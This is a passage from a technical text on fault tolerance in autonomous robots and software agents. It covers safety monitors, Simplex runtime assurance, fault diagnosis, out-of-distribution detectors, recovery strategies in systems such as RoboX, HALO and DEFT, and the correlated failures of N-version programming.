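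Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same scenarios in both. They should compare individual scenarios as well as totals, because similar totals can hide disagreements. Suppose a car comes dangerously close to a dummy in 10 of 50 scenarios on a test track and in 12 of the same 50 in the simulator, but only eight scenarios are dangerous in both. The rates are similar, at 20 and 24 percent, but the simulator missed two of the ten real dangers and gave four false alarms.

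Even very realistic test beds can differ from the real system in unexpected ways. When Remote Agent made its first plan in flight, its search took a different course from the one seen on the ground, though the plan was still correct. Nayak and colleagues later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that was not the same on the spacecraft and the test bed.

The journalist McHale quotes Muscettola, one of the developers, as saying that about 3,000 runs on the ground never produced the deadlock that later stopped the executive. A deadlock that occurred in one run in 1,000 would have had a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in those tests. Either the team was very unlucky in flight, or the timing on the spacecraft made the deadlock more likely than it was on the ground.

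### Why a passed test suite can mislead

Developers repair the faults that their tests find, so a test suite becomes a poorer guide to the remaining faults the longer they use it. Suppose the parcel robot has 100 faults and the tests trigger 60 of them. After the developers repair those 60, every test passes, but 40 faults remain. The Dala results have this weakness. The developers of BIP-B had corrected it using the experiments on BIP-A, and the researchers then tested it with the same 293 scripts. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those scripts, and a fresh set of variants would have been a fairer test.

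New tests help, but they still cover only a sample of the conditions a system could face. To show statistically that the risk of a rare, serious failure is low, a car would have to drive an impractically long distance without one.

Any change to the software can also invalidate earlier test results. In the months before Remote Agent's flight, the team no longer had time to repeat all the tests after each repair. A board therefore reviewed every proposed change and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the mission to avoid triggering it, because a repair might have introduced a fault that nobody had time to find. The effects of even a small repair can be hard to confine in a learned component. Retraining a camera network to recognise barriers in snow may change all its weights, so the developers also have to retest whether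 it recognises barriers in sunshine.

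## Detecting errors during operation

Some faults survive every proof and test, so the robot must also detect the errors they cause during operation. Lussier and colleagues distinguish preemptive checks, which run while the service is suspended, from concurrent checks, which run during deliveries. Preemptive checks, such as the parcel robot's brake test in the depot each morning, can reveal faults that are still dormant. Concurrent checks have to be quick and can use only what the robot's sensors and programs report at the time.

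Concurrent detectors differ in how much their designers must know about correct behaviour. A timer needs only a deadline, while a diagnosis program needs a model of every component it covers. With more knowledge, a detector can catch subtler errors, but that knowledge takes more work to collect, and any part of it may be wrong.

### Deadlines and plausible values in a museum robot

RoboX, a 115-kilogram tour guide robot, used the two simplest kinds of detector. Up to 11 of these robots moved among visitors at the Swiss national exhibition in 2002. Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues describe how they kept the robots from hurting anyone in *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*.

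A watchdog is a timer that a healthy task keeps resetting. If the task crashes or hangs, the timer runs out and raises an alarm. RoboX had watchdogs on four tasks: the speed controller, obstacle avoidance, and the programs that read the laser scanners and the bumpers. When one of these tasks failed, a program called the security controller either restarted it or stopped the robot, switched on a warning light and e-mailed the maintenance staff.

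The security controller and the operating system it ran on could also fail, so the controller sent its own sign of life to a small separate processor. If the signal stopped, that processor sounded an alarm and short-circuited the motors, which stopped the robot.

How long a watchdog should wait depends on how fast the machine moves. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a driverless racing car whose programs send a similar "heartbeat". Such cars can exceed 170 miles an hour, or 76 metres a second. At that speed, with a timeout of a tenth of a second, the car would travel 7.6 metres before the watchdog reacted, while RoboX at its top speed of 0.6 metres a second would travel six centimetres. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more false alarms when a healthy task is briefly late.

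A watchdog checks only the timing of a task's reports, not their content. If RoboX's obstacle avoidance had output "nothing ahead" ten times a second while a child stood in front of the robot, the watchdog would not have detected the error.

Reasonableness checks test whether a value lies in a permitted range, changes at a possible rate or agrees with another value, and they raise an alarm or discard the value if it doesn't. RoboX's separate processor checked that the robot never exceeded its maximum speed. If a bug had made the speed controller command two metres a second, the task would still have run on time, but this check would have stopped the robot. The processor also checked that the security controller acknowledged every bumper contact, so it could detect a main computer that was running but not responding to collisions.

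These checks miss wrong values that look normal. Visitors and untrained staff sometimes pushed a RoboX without first disconnecting its motors, which made the robot lose track of its position. This was the most common critical failure of the navigation computer. Neither a watchdog nor a speed check detects it, because a lost robot can still run every task on time and stay below the speed limit.

Few publications describe reasonableness checks, but Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, suspect that robot code often contains them. If so, counting papers underestimates how much error detection robots use.

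Some dangerous behaviour passes checks on both the programs and the data because it is wrong only in context. In the racing car's competition, a yellow flag limits cars to 65 miles an hour. A car driving at 100 under a yellow flag may have healthy programs and accurate sensors, and 100 is a normal speed for it. Harder and colleagues therefore monitor behaviour separately. This monitoring requires information about the rules and the current situation.

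### A safety bag between the plan and the motors

The safety bag of the LAAS architecture is a program named R2C (Request and Resource Checker). The executive program above it, OpenPRS, breaks each step of the plan into requests for individual functions. R2C checks each request against its rules and the robot's current state, and it can also interrupt a running function.

Suppose a rover has extended its arm to examine a rock when a faulty plan triggers a request to drive to the next one. OpenPRS is running on time and the requested speed is within limits, so a watchdog and a range check would let the request through. R2C has a record that the arm is out and a rule against driving with it out, so it rejects the request. This protects the arm, but the rover is still at the first rock, and a higher layer has to find a way to continue.

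R2C can enforce only the rules that someone has written, and it depends on a correct record of the robot's state. If a broken sensor wrongly reports that the arm is folded, R2C will let the rover drive. R2C also controls only the requests exchanged with the functional modules, not what happens inside them. If it permits a request to drive to a door, the rover can still end up at a wall if the navigation module steers badly.

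Using the same information as the rest of the software gives a safety bag more data for its checks but exposes it to the same errors. By contrast, few faults in the main computer could corrupt the checks made by RoboX's separate processor, but that processor monitored only speed, bumpers and signs of life, so it could not have enforced a rule about an arm or a closed street.

### Deriving a rule and its margin from a hazard

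Developers need a systematic way to find safety rules, or they will write only the ones they happen to think of. In the hazard analysis HAZOP, they take each step of the robot's task and apply guide words such as "no", "late", "more" and "other than". For the parcel robot, one line of the analysis could lead to a rule like this:

1. The step is "brake for a pedestrian", and the guide word is "late".
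2. The robot would hit the pedestrian, so the severity is high.
3. The robot must therefore never touch a person while it is moving.
4. In terms the robot can measure, this becomes □(speed > 0 → distance > 0).

The monitor has to act before the distance reaches zero, so the developers add a margin. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres a second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and its sensors, monitor and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond. It covers 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 metres before it starts to slow down and 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres while braking. With 0.1 metres added for measurement error, the monitor has to act at 1.3 metres.

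This margin is enough for a person who stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second, they cover another 1.95 metres in the 1.3 seconds before it stops, and the margin grows to 3.25 metres. On a busy pavement somebody is nearly always that close, so a robot with this rule would hardly move. Driving more slowly is often the better solution. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres a second, the margin is about 1.3 metres even for an approaching pedestrian.

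Some hazards have no natural margin. For example, a touch sensor on a motorised walking frame may report only whether the user is holding the handle, with no intermediate reading to serve as a warning. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* sets out when a margin can exist and proposes an alternative for when it can't, using a robotic walking frame as its example.

A monitor is also the wrong remedy for many hazards. LAAS and the company Sterela analysed a robot that measures the brightness of runway lights at airports. They generated 1,623 possible deviations from the planned mission and identified ten serious hazards. They assigned four to the monitor: dangerous speed, an unknown position, entry into a forbidden zone, and collision. The other six needed operating rules or mechanical design. For instance, the control tower has to make sure that the robot doesn't start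 work on a runway still open to aircraft.

### When a rule is safe but too strict

The monitor's reactions are hard to work out by hand when several values matter at once. The method in *SMOF* (Safety Monitoring Framework) starts from the hazard analysis and uses formal verification to generate the rules automatically. In a presentation of the same method, also titled *SMOF*, Masson (2016) describes its use on a mobile platform with an arm. The hazard analysis had 100 lines with some degree of severity, which led to 13 conditions for the monitor to maintain. The monitor could brake the platform or lock the arm.

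Suppose one of these conditions is that the arm must not be extended while the platform drives too fast. Two arm positions and three ranges of speed give six states:

| Arm | Speed | Kind of state | Suitable reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| folded | low | safe | none |
| folded | close to the limit | warning | lock the arm |
| folded | above the limit | warning | lock the arm |
| extended | low | safe | none |
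| extended | close to the limit | warning | brake |
| extended | above the limit | catastrophic | too late |

In a warning state, the robot could reach the catastrophic state in a single step. When its arm is folded and its speed is close to the limit, the robot could extend the arm and accelerate at the same time, so the monitor must lock the arm in this state.

SMOF requires the rules to be permissive as well as safe, because a monitor that always kept the brakes on would also prevent the catastrophe. The strict version of this requirement is that every non-catastrophic state must remain reachable from every other one. The reactions in the table meet it, because a fast robot can slow down and then extend its arm. An emergency stop that only a technician can release would violate it, because the robot could not drive again by itself.

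LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that this strict requirement is often why the tool finds no solution. LAAS has since added an aid that diagnoses rules that are safe but too restrictive, and has studied how to suggest further interventions. The method has been tried on robots from three companies, including a robot that feeds livestock.

### Simplex, and when to take control away

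A safety bag checks individual requests, whereas the Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller when it becomes dangerous. This approach, known generally as runtime assurance, lets developers use a controller they can't verify, such as a neural network. A Simplex system has an unverified advanced controller, a simpler verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

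The monitor needs to know two sets of states. S contains all safe states, such as those in which the robot isn't touching an obstacle. R contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system in S from then on. R is the smaller set, because a robot half a metre from a wall at full speed is still safe but beyond help. At each check, the system goes through these steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command u in the current state x.
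2. The monitor calculates Next(x, u), the set of all states the system could pass through before the fallback could take over at the following check.
3. If Next(x, u) ⊆ R, the monitor passes the command to the motors.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes control at once, while the system is still in R.
5. The advanced controller may get control back later, when the state is well inside R.

A system that starts in R never leaves S, because every command the monitor allows keeps it in R, and the fallback can keep it safe starting from any state in R. The proof requires no assumptions about how the advanced controller behaves.

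Suppose the parcel robot is driving towards a wall and its fallback brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. At speed v, the fallback needs v² / 3 metres to stop, so R contains the states in which the wall is at least that far away. The robot is driving at 1.5 metres a second, the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to one metre per second squared. In the worst case, the robot will travel 0.32 metres before the next check and reach 1.7 metres a second, from which the fallback needs 0.96 metres to stop.

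If the wall is 1.5 metres away, 1.18 metres will remain at the next check, and the advanced controller keeps control. If the wall is one metre away, only 0.68 metres will remain, so the monitor immediately switches to the fallback, which stops the robot after 0.75 metres, a quarter of a metre from the wall. A monitor that tested only whether the present state was in R would have let the robot continue, because its stopping distance of 0.75 metres is less than one metre, and by the next check the robot could have been too close to the wall to stop in time.

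The guarantee holds only if the numbers it relies on are accurate. If wet leaves halve the braking power, the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop instead of 0.75, so R is too large. The measured distance can also be wrong. Simplex can't correct a perception error that the monitor shares with the learned controller, although it can contain the controller's bad decisions.

### Finding the component at fault

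The detectors described so far can stop a dangerous action without knowing its cause. Model-based diagnosis also tries to find the cause. It compares the robot's sensor readings with a model's predictions, and the difference is called the residual. Small residuals are normal because sensors are noisy, but one that exceeds a threshold indicates an error.

Crestani and colleagues use residuals on a small robot that makes deliveries in an office. A single residual rarely identifies the faulty component, so they look at the pattern across several, which they call a signature. The parcel robot could compare three figures for its speed: the speed a model predicts from the motor command, the speed at which its wheels turn, and the speed its laser scanner measures relative to the street.

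| Cause | Command and wheels | Command and laser | Wheels and laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wheel sensor | differ | agree | differ |
| Weak motor | differ | differ | agree |
| Faulty laser scanner | agree | differ | differ |
| Wheels slipping on ice | agree | differ | differ |

The last two causes have the same signature, so a diagnosis program with only these measurements can't distinguish a laser fault, which requires a repair, from an icy street, which requires slower driving. Another sensor, such as an accelerometer, might separate them.

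The table also applies only when there is a single cause. If a wheel sensor is broken and a motor is weak at the same time, all three figures may differ. Crestani and colleagues criticise existing diagnosis methods for neglecting multiple, linked and temporary faults. They also think methods that learn from past data suit robots poorly, because engineers know a great deal about how a robot works but have few records of its failures.

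Remote Agent's diagnosis engine handled combinations of faults by reasoning about probabilities. Its model listed the ways each spacecraft component could work or fail, and the sensor readings that would result. The engine tracked the executive's commands and predicted the readings. When a reading contradicted the prediction, the engine searched for the most probable set of working and failed components that explained all the readings.

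Suppose the executive orders the camera off, but the sensor on the power switch still reports "on". Assume, for illustration, that the switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck, the switch sensor has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, and the sensor for the camera's current has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong. If the current sensor reports current, either the switch is stuck or both sensors are wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1 in 100,000, so a stuck switch is 100 times more likely. If the current sensor reports no current, a wrong switch sensor is 2,500 times more likely than a stuck switch, because a stuck switch would require the current sensor to be wrong as well.

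The engine then used the same model to search for an efficient set of commands that would restore the function the executive needed. NASA simulated several failures during Deep Space One's flight. The engine got an electronics unit working again by reactivating it and correctly identified a sensor reading as false. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, the engine selected a steering mode that didn't need it.

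The engine's model covered valves, switches and sensors, but not the deadlock that stopped the executive on that flight. A deadline for the command that the executive failed to carry out could have exposed the error without any model of the spacecraft.

### Pictures unlike the training data

A neural network that processes camera images has no such model of its correct output, so detectors for learned components instead check whether the input resembles the training data. An input that doesn't is called "out of distribution". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews monitors for these components, which are used in driverless cars, among other systems.

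The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence. A network that classifies pictures produces a score z for each class. It then divides e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes, which gives shares that add up to one. If the classes are "barrier", "pedestrian" and "clear", scores of 6, 1 and 0 give "barrier" a share of 99 percent, while scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give it 51 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the detector accepts the first answer and raises an alarm at the second.

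This takes almost no extra computing power, but the shares only compare the classes the network was trained to recognise. A sofa left on the pavement might get 99 percent for "barrier" because it looks even less like the other two. Other detectors compare the activity inside the network with its activity on the training pictures, and raise an alarm if even the closest match differs too much. Developers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This takes several times the computing power, and networks trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake.

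Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would miss many errors. Suppose the robot's camera takes 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The network misreads 40 of the unfamiliar pictures and 1 percent of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 99. The detector flags all 100 unfamiliar pictures, so it catches 40 of the 139 errors, or 29 percent. The other 60 alarms are for pictures the network read correctly. A failure detector, which is designed to predict whether the network's answer is wrong, is closer to what the robot needs, but it has to learn from examples of past errors and may not recognise new ones.

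Harder and colleagues avoided learned detectors in the racing car because they regard them as black boxes that can't guarantee safety. That choice is reasonable for checking speeds and positions, but harder to make for a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, because no simple rule could replace the detector.

### The price of a false alarm

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny in a laboratory can make a robot useless. Suppose a detector examines one picture a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures. That comes to 3.6 false alarms an hour, so if every alarm stops the robot, it halts for no reason about every 17 minutes.

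Researchers often compare detectors at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs. On the parcel robot, rejecting the other 5 percent would cause 180 false stops an hour. A detector can therefore do very well in such a comparison and still be useless on the street, unless it also works at a threshold that rejects far fewer familiar inputs.

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms, because real problems are rare. If one picture in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 percent of these, 100 hours of driving will produce about 34 justified alarms and 360 false ones. An operator who finds that 11 out of 12 alarms are false will soon stop taking them seriously.

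Developers could require three alarms in a row before the robot stops. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to one in a billion checks, but consecutive pictures tend to show the same odd reflection, so the real improvement is much smaller. The extra two-second delay is also too long when a pedestrian is close, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels three metres in that time.

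If a detector checks one picture a second, its false-alarm rate must be below 0.0035 percent to allow only one false stop in an eight-hour shift. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 86,400 independent ordinary pictures without a false alarm. That is 24 hours of driving, and considerably more in practice, because neighbouring pictures are too alike to count as independent.

False stops become more frequent as detectors are added. Ten detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, would cause up to 36 false stops an hour. For a related reason, Mediouni and colleagues object to methods that build a diagnosis program for every detectable fault, because many faults never affect what the system has to achieve and the extra components slow the system down. They first simulate each fault to estimate how likely it is to make the system break a requirement, and add detection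 and recovery only where that risk is too high.

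## Recovering from errors with safe states, reconfiguration and redundancy

After a justified alarm, the robot can return to an earlier state (rollback), enter a new one (rollforward) or use redundancy to mask the error (compensation). The choice depends largely on whether the error is still confined to a program's memory or has already caused the robot to move.

### Why a robot can't return to a saved state

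In rollback, a program regularly saves its state in a checkpoint. After an error, it loads the last checkpoint and continues from there. This suits calculations, because only the program's state needs restoring. If the parcel robot's route planner crashes during a search, it can reload the map and parcel list and search again, losing only a few seconds.

Suppose the navigation program saves the robot's position once a minute and crashes 40 seconds after the last save. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot may have travelled 60 metres since then, so loading the old position would introduce a new error. The street map in the same checkpoint is still usable. Developers therefore have the robot restore only the data that can't have changed and measure the rest again. The robot can also drive back to where it was, but this takes time and battery charge, and it doesn't undo physical damage, such as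 to a parcel dropped in a puddle.

Rollback is also harder when programs exchange messages. If the navigation program returns to its state from a minute earlier, the planner may still be using positions it received during that minute. The planner then has to roll back too, and so does every program that used its results. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) mentions "coordinated atomic actions", a scheme that lets interacting components recover together.

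Robots therefore rely mostly on rollforward. Powell and colleagues regard planning as a general form of rollforward, because a planner can start from the robot's current state and look for a way to reach the remaining goals.

A retry, a restart or a reboot is often enough to get past an elusive fault. Operators can also restart a working program before a slow memory leak causes trouble. Another option, data diversity, changes the input slightly. For example, if the planner crashes on one exact starting point, it may work from a point ten centimetres away.

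Masking is the form of compensation that causes no interruption, so it suits machines that can't stop. Suppose a robot has three speed sensors, each wrong 1 percent of the time, and uses the majority reading. If the sensors fail independently, at least two are wrong about 0.03 percent of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). But if all three sensors run the same faulty program, they will be wrong together.

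### What a software agent can undo

Software agents can recover from errors more easily than robots because much of what they change is data. A coding agent can restore files from a version-control system, and a database can cancel a set of changes before they become final. But an agent cannot take back an e-mail that someone has read or a password that has leaked. It can only limit the damage by sending a correction or changing the password.

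Restoring only the agent's own memory can do harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and crashes before recording the payment. After a rollback, the invoice appears unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Developers can prevent this by giving every payment a unique number, so the bank rejects a second order with the same number. Where no such protection exists, developers can delay outgoing e-mails for a few minutes or require a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out.

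Rollback also helps only if the agent acts differently afterwards, and it would not have done so in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Where stopping is safe

The simplest way for a robot to recover from an error is to enter a safe state, which for most robots means stopping. Stopping worked well for RoboX, a museum guide that moved slowly among people who could walk round it. Even there, whether stopping was safe depended on the surroundings, since a heavy robot blocking an emergency exit is a hazard during a fire.

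A car that stops in its lane on a motorway is much more dangerous. Suppose a driver approaching at 130 kilometres an hour notices the stationary car 100 metres ahead, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 147 metres to stop and will hit the car unless the next lane is free. The hard shoulder would be a better place to stop, but to reach it the car must steer and detect traffic beside it, and the fault may have disabled these functions. Developers therefore need several safe states and a rule for choosing among them according to which functions still work.

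A drone in flight can't make itself safe by switching off. If its motors stop 30 metres up, it hits the ground after 2.5 seconds at about 87 kilometres an hour. Hovering is safe only while the battery lasts and the drone knows its position, and landing requires clear ground below. A fixed-wing aeroplane can't hover. According to Atkins, a mobile robot can tolerate a planner that sometimes misses a deadline, because the robot can slow down or stop, but fully automated flight requires guaranteed response times and fault tolerance.

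The architectures that Crestani and Godary-Dejean compared usually respond to errors by stopping the robot. This is adequate for a slow robot indoors, but it leaves the hardest part of recovery unsolved for a faster machine.

### Stopping a racing car with broken software

The HALO architecture, which Harder and colleagues developed for their driverless racing car, treats stopping as a task that can itself fail. An emergency stop locks the brakes and shuts off the engine, which can make a fast car spin, so it is the last resort. In a "graceful stop", the car's normal speed controller receives a target speed of zero and brakes gradually. That requires several programs to be working, so a health monitor chooses the gentlest method still available:

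| Program that has failed | How the car stops |
|---|---|
| Steering | ordinary graceful stop |
| Graceful stop | the monitor sends the target speed of zero itself |
| Speed controller | the monitor sends a moderate braking command |
| Link to the brakes and steering | the engine shuts off, on a signal from race control or the team |

Some failures don't require an immediate stop. The car may keep driving for 25 seconds without receiving race flags and for ten seconds without contact with its base station, because parts of the track have poor radio coverage. It may drive for only half a second without satellite positions. At 40 metres a second it covers 20 metres in that time, the longest distance the team considered safe to drive on an estimated position.

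HALO can also reconfigure the system so that the car keeps driving with reduced performance. The car normally gets its position 100 times a second from a filter that combines satellite data with motion sensors and wheel speed. If the filter's estimate of its own standard deviation exceeds 35 centimetres, a selection program switches to the more accurate of two satellite receivers, which supply only 20 positions a second. At 150 miles an hour, the car then travels 3.4 metres between positions instead of 0.7, so it slows down. The program switches back only after several good estimates in a row, which keeps it from alternating rapidly between the two sources. Harder and colleagues ruled out voting between sensors because the car had too few of them and the competition's rules prohibited adding more.

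The evidence comes from three cases recorded at the racetracks in Indianapolis and Las Vegas. In one, the filter's uncertainty rose just above the limit while the satellite data remained accurate, and HALO switched sources. In another, the selection program crashed. The health monitor passed on satellite positions in its place, then triggered a graceful stop when the program supplying those positions also failed. In the third, the car was overtaking a rival, and its perception software repeatedly lost the other car or wrongly reported it as safely behind. HALO allowed the lane change only after enough of the latest measurements showed a gap of at least 30 metres, which kept the car from cutting in too early.

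Harder and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little time on the tracks to test each module rigorously. Three successes show that the mechanisms can work, but not how often they miss a fault. The monitor's half-second wait to be sure that the selection program had crashed is also a weakness, because at 40 metres a second the car would travel 20 metres in that time with no new position reaching its controllers. HALO also depends on its monitors working correctly, although the health monitor and the graceful-stop program check each other.

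### Finishing a task with a damaged arm

Robot arms usually stop when they detect a fault, as safety standards require. Briscoe-Martinez, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Moving On, Even When You're Broken*, call this "fail-freeze" and consider it too conservative. Their example is the Mars rover Curiosity, whose drill took no samples for about eighteen months until engineers found another way to drill. They want robots to be "fail-active", so that a damaged robot continues with whatever abilities it has left.

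Their method, DEFT, plans movements for an arm with seven joints. It describes the arm's condition with 28 numbers, four for each joint: the lowest and highest possible angle, and the lowest and highest possible speed. A locked joint has the same lowest and highest angle.

The planner is a diffusion model, a neural network that gradually turns random noise into a useful result. DEFT starts with a random movement and improves it in 25 steps. At each step, it sets the start and end to the required positions and clips any value outside the joints' limits. Another input specifies whether the hand may move freely or must keep its orientation and follow a straight line, as when it pushes a drawer shut.

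Training such a network takes many examples of damaged arms moving successfully. To produce them, the researchers planned movements for a healthy arm, then chose joint limits that each movement already stayed within. This way, they avoided the hard problem of planning movements for thousands of damaged arms.

In simulation, they tried about 4,700 combinations of locked, restricted or slowed joints. They compared DEFT with the conventional planning methods that had produced its training data:

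| Type of movement | Conventional methods | DEFT |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.9% successful | 74.5% successful |
| Free | 42.4% | 99.6% |
| Straight line, fixed orientation | 30.9% | 46.4% |

DEFT succeeded 73.6 percent of the time on failures unlike those in the training data and 78.3 percent of the time on familiar ones. Its success rate for straight lines was low partly because the researchers hadn't checked that a damaged arm could make every movement in the test.

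They then restricted the joints of a real arm and gave it two tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, the arm had to open a drawer, push an object to where the arm could grasp it, put the object in the drawer and close the drawer. DEFT succeeded in all ten runs, a version of DEFT without damage information in six, and the conventional method in none. In the second task, the arm had to wipe a whiteboard with its elbow locked. DEFT scored 1.00 on average, the version without damage information 0.93, and the conventional method 0.35.

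Ten successes out of ten are encouraging, but a method that fails a quarter of the time would still achieve this in about one series out of 18. It is also uncertain how much the damage information helped. In simulation, the uninformed version stayed within the joint limits only one or two percentage points less often than the full one. Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues attribute its poorer results on the real arm partly to the fact that it also lacked the step that fixes the start and end positions.

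DEFT also needs its 28 numbers as input. The researchers already knew them in these experiments, and left detecting failures to future work. On a working robot, a diagnosis program would have to detect that the elbow is stuck and at what angle. If the diagnosis was wrong, DEFT would plan for an arm that doesn't match the real one.

### A second program for the same job

HALO can replace a program that has crashed, and DEFT can work around a broken joint. Neither would help the parcel robot if its route planner ran normally but produced a wrong route because of a development fault. Handling that fault requires design diversity, which here means a second version of the planner with a different design.

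In a recovery block, the variants take turns. For the parcel robot, it would work like this:

1. The program saves its state, and the main planner computes a route.
2. An acceptance test checks the route. For example, the streets must connect, none may be closed, and the battery must last.
3. If the route fails the test, the program restores the saved state and a simpler backup planner tries.
4. If no planner produces an acceptable route, the robot goes into a safe state.

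Suppose the main planner gets 100 of 10,000 routes wrong, and the test catches 90 of them. If the backup planner fails on 5 percent of those 90, four or five routes remain unsolved, plus the ten that the test missed. Failures fall from 100 to about 15, and the test missed about two thirds of these, so improving the test would help more than improving the backup.

In N-version programming, all the variants run and the system uses the majority result. This requires no acceptance test, but a program must be able to compare the results. If three versions calculate steering angles of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 degrees, all three may be good enough, but a voter that requires identical numbers finds no majority. Powell and colleagues list such precision problems, along with faults that several versions share, as the main causes of failure in these systems.

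The Airbus A320 combines self-checking with spare computers. Each flight control computer runs two differently designed programs, one to control the aircraft and one to check it. If they disagree, the computer disconnects its output and another takes over. Four such computers control the aircraft's pitch. They are of two types, with different processors and manufacturers, so together they run four different pitch programs. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, but a single computer can safely disconnect because the others keep controlling the aircraft. If all the computers fail, the pilots still have limited manual control.

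The railway control system at Rome's Termini station has three computers that vote, with programs written by separate teams in different languages. When one computer disagrees with the other two, a hardware device isolates it, and the remaining two must then agree with each other.

Such designs cost more, though not necessarily twice as much. One study that Powell and colleagues cite found that fault tolerance added 42 to 71 percent to the cost of a real system, from functional specification to system tests. Another study estimated the increase at 60 percent.

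### The LAAS planner with two models

LAAS applied this idea to the decisional layer, where the 2005 survey had found little tolerance of development faults. The researchers ruled out voting because two good plans can be completely different. They used something close to a recovery block instead, with two planners and a coordinating program, FTplan. Both planners used the same planning software, IxTeT, but had different models of what the robot could do. Powell and colleagues describe four ways to detect that a plan has gone wrong:

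- A watchdog stops a search that takes too long.
- A plan analyser checks a finished plan against a set of rules before the robot carries it out.
- A failure detector reports an action that has failed during execution.
- A goal checker verifies that the robot has really achieved its goals.

After each detected error, FTplan switches to the other planner, which plans from the robot's current state. If both planners fail in a row from the same state, FTplan alerts the operator so that the robot can go into a safe state. FTplan doesn't permanently exclude a planner that has failed, because a correct plan can fail when the robot meets an obstacle, and a faulty model may work well in a situation that doesn't activate the fault. FTplan has no backup, so it has to be simple enough for its developers to show, or at least assume, that it contains no faults.

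The first model had already worked on a real robot, indoors and outdoors. The researchers deliberately made the second one different. For example, the first describes the robot's position by coordinates, while the second uses named places such as "starting point", so the two models had to represent movement differently.

To test the system, the researchers simulated a planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, contact an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point. They designed four missions and four worlds with increasingly difficult obstacles. In the hardest combination, the rover had to visit five rocks and use four communication windows on a 12-by-12-metre field with five long, thin obstacles. They compared a rover that had only the first model with one that had both models and FTplan.

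They then injected faults by making 28 mutations, or small deliberate changes, to the first model. A mutation might give an action the wrong duration. They ran each of the 16 combinations of mission and world three times because the timing of the robot's software varied from run to run. Each fault therefore required 48 runs of about 20 minutes, or 16 hours.

The rover with FTplan missed fewer goals of every kind. A stricter measure counted a mission as failed if the rover missed a single goal. On this measure, the reported improvement was 41 percent in the three easier worlds. It was 29 percent with the hardest world included, where even a planner without injected faults often found no plan.

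The prototype had no plan analyser, because designing one is a separate research problem. FTplan therefore often detected a faulty plan only when an action failed, and by then the rover might have missed a communication window. This is probably why the rover with FTplan and a faulty first model did worse than an ordinary rover with a correct model. Checking a plan before it starts would help, because an error is then still confined to the computer and switching to the second planner loses only time.

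The mechanisms took little computing time. *Fault tolerant planning*, another account of the work, reports "no significant impact on performance". This is plausible, because the second planner normally runs only after the first has failed. The finding doesn't cover the effort of writing a second model and updating it whenever the robot changes.

A more serious limitation is that all 28 faults were injected into the first model, so the second never contained an injected fault. The experiment therefore shows that FTplan can make good use of a sound alternative, but not how often two models written for the same robot would contain faults that defeat the same mission.

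### Why separately written programs fail together

Calculations of the benefit of N-version programming had assumed that independently developed programs would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this assumption for ordinary programs. As Ganssle summarises the experiment, 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same requirements, and each program went through a million automated tests. Many programs failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, though only for the problem they had chosen.

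Programmers working alone can still make the same mistake, because some cases are harder than others. For example, several may overlook that a street is open only on market days, while hardly any will get an ordinary street wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already expressed this idea mathematically. Let x be a demand, such as a request for a route, and let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. For one particular demand, two independently written versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, the probability that both fail is

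E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average probability of failure and Var(θ) is its variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from one demand to another. Independence would give only the first term. The variance can't be negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly that often only if every demand is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on a tenth of the demands and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails with an average probability of 0.01. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. The true probability is a tenth of 0.1², or 0.001, ten times as high. Once one version has failed, the demand must be one of the hard ones, so the other version fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01.

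The effect of a majority vote among three versions depends on the same function:

| Difficulty of the demands | One version fails | Two or more of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| the same for all | 1% | 0.03% |
| θ = 0.1 on a tenth, 0 elsewhere | 1% | 0.28% |
| θ = 0.8 on one in 80, 0 elsewhere | 1% | 1.12% |

In the second row, voting still reduces failures by a factor of more than three, but the factor would be over 30 if the versions failed independently. In the last row, voting can increase failures because most versions are wrong on the few hard demands and can outvote a correct one. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition for when several versions are better than one.

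### When diversity still pays

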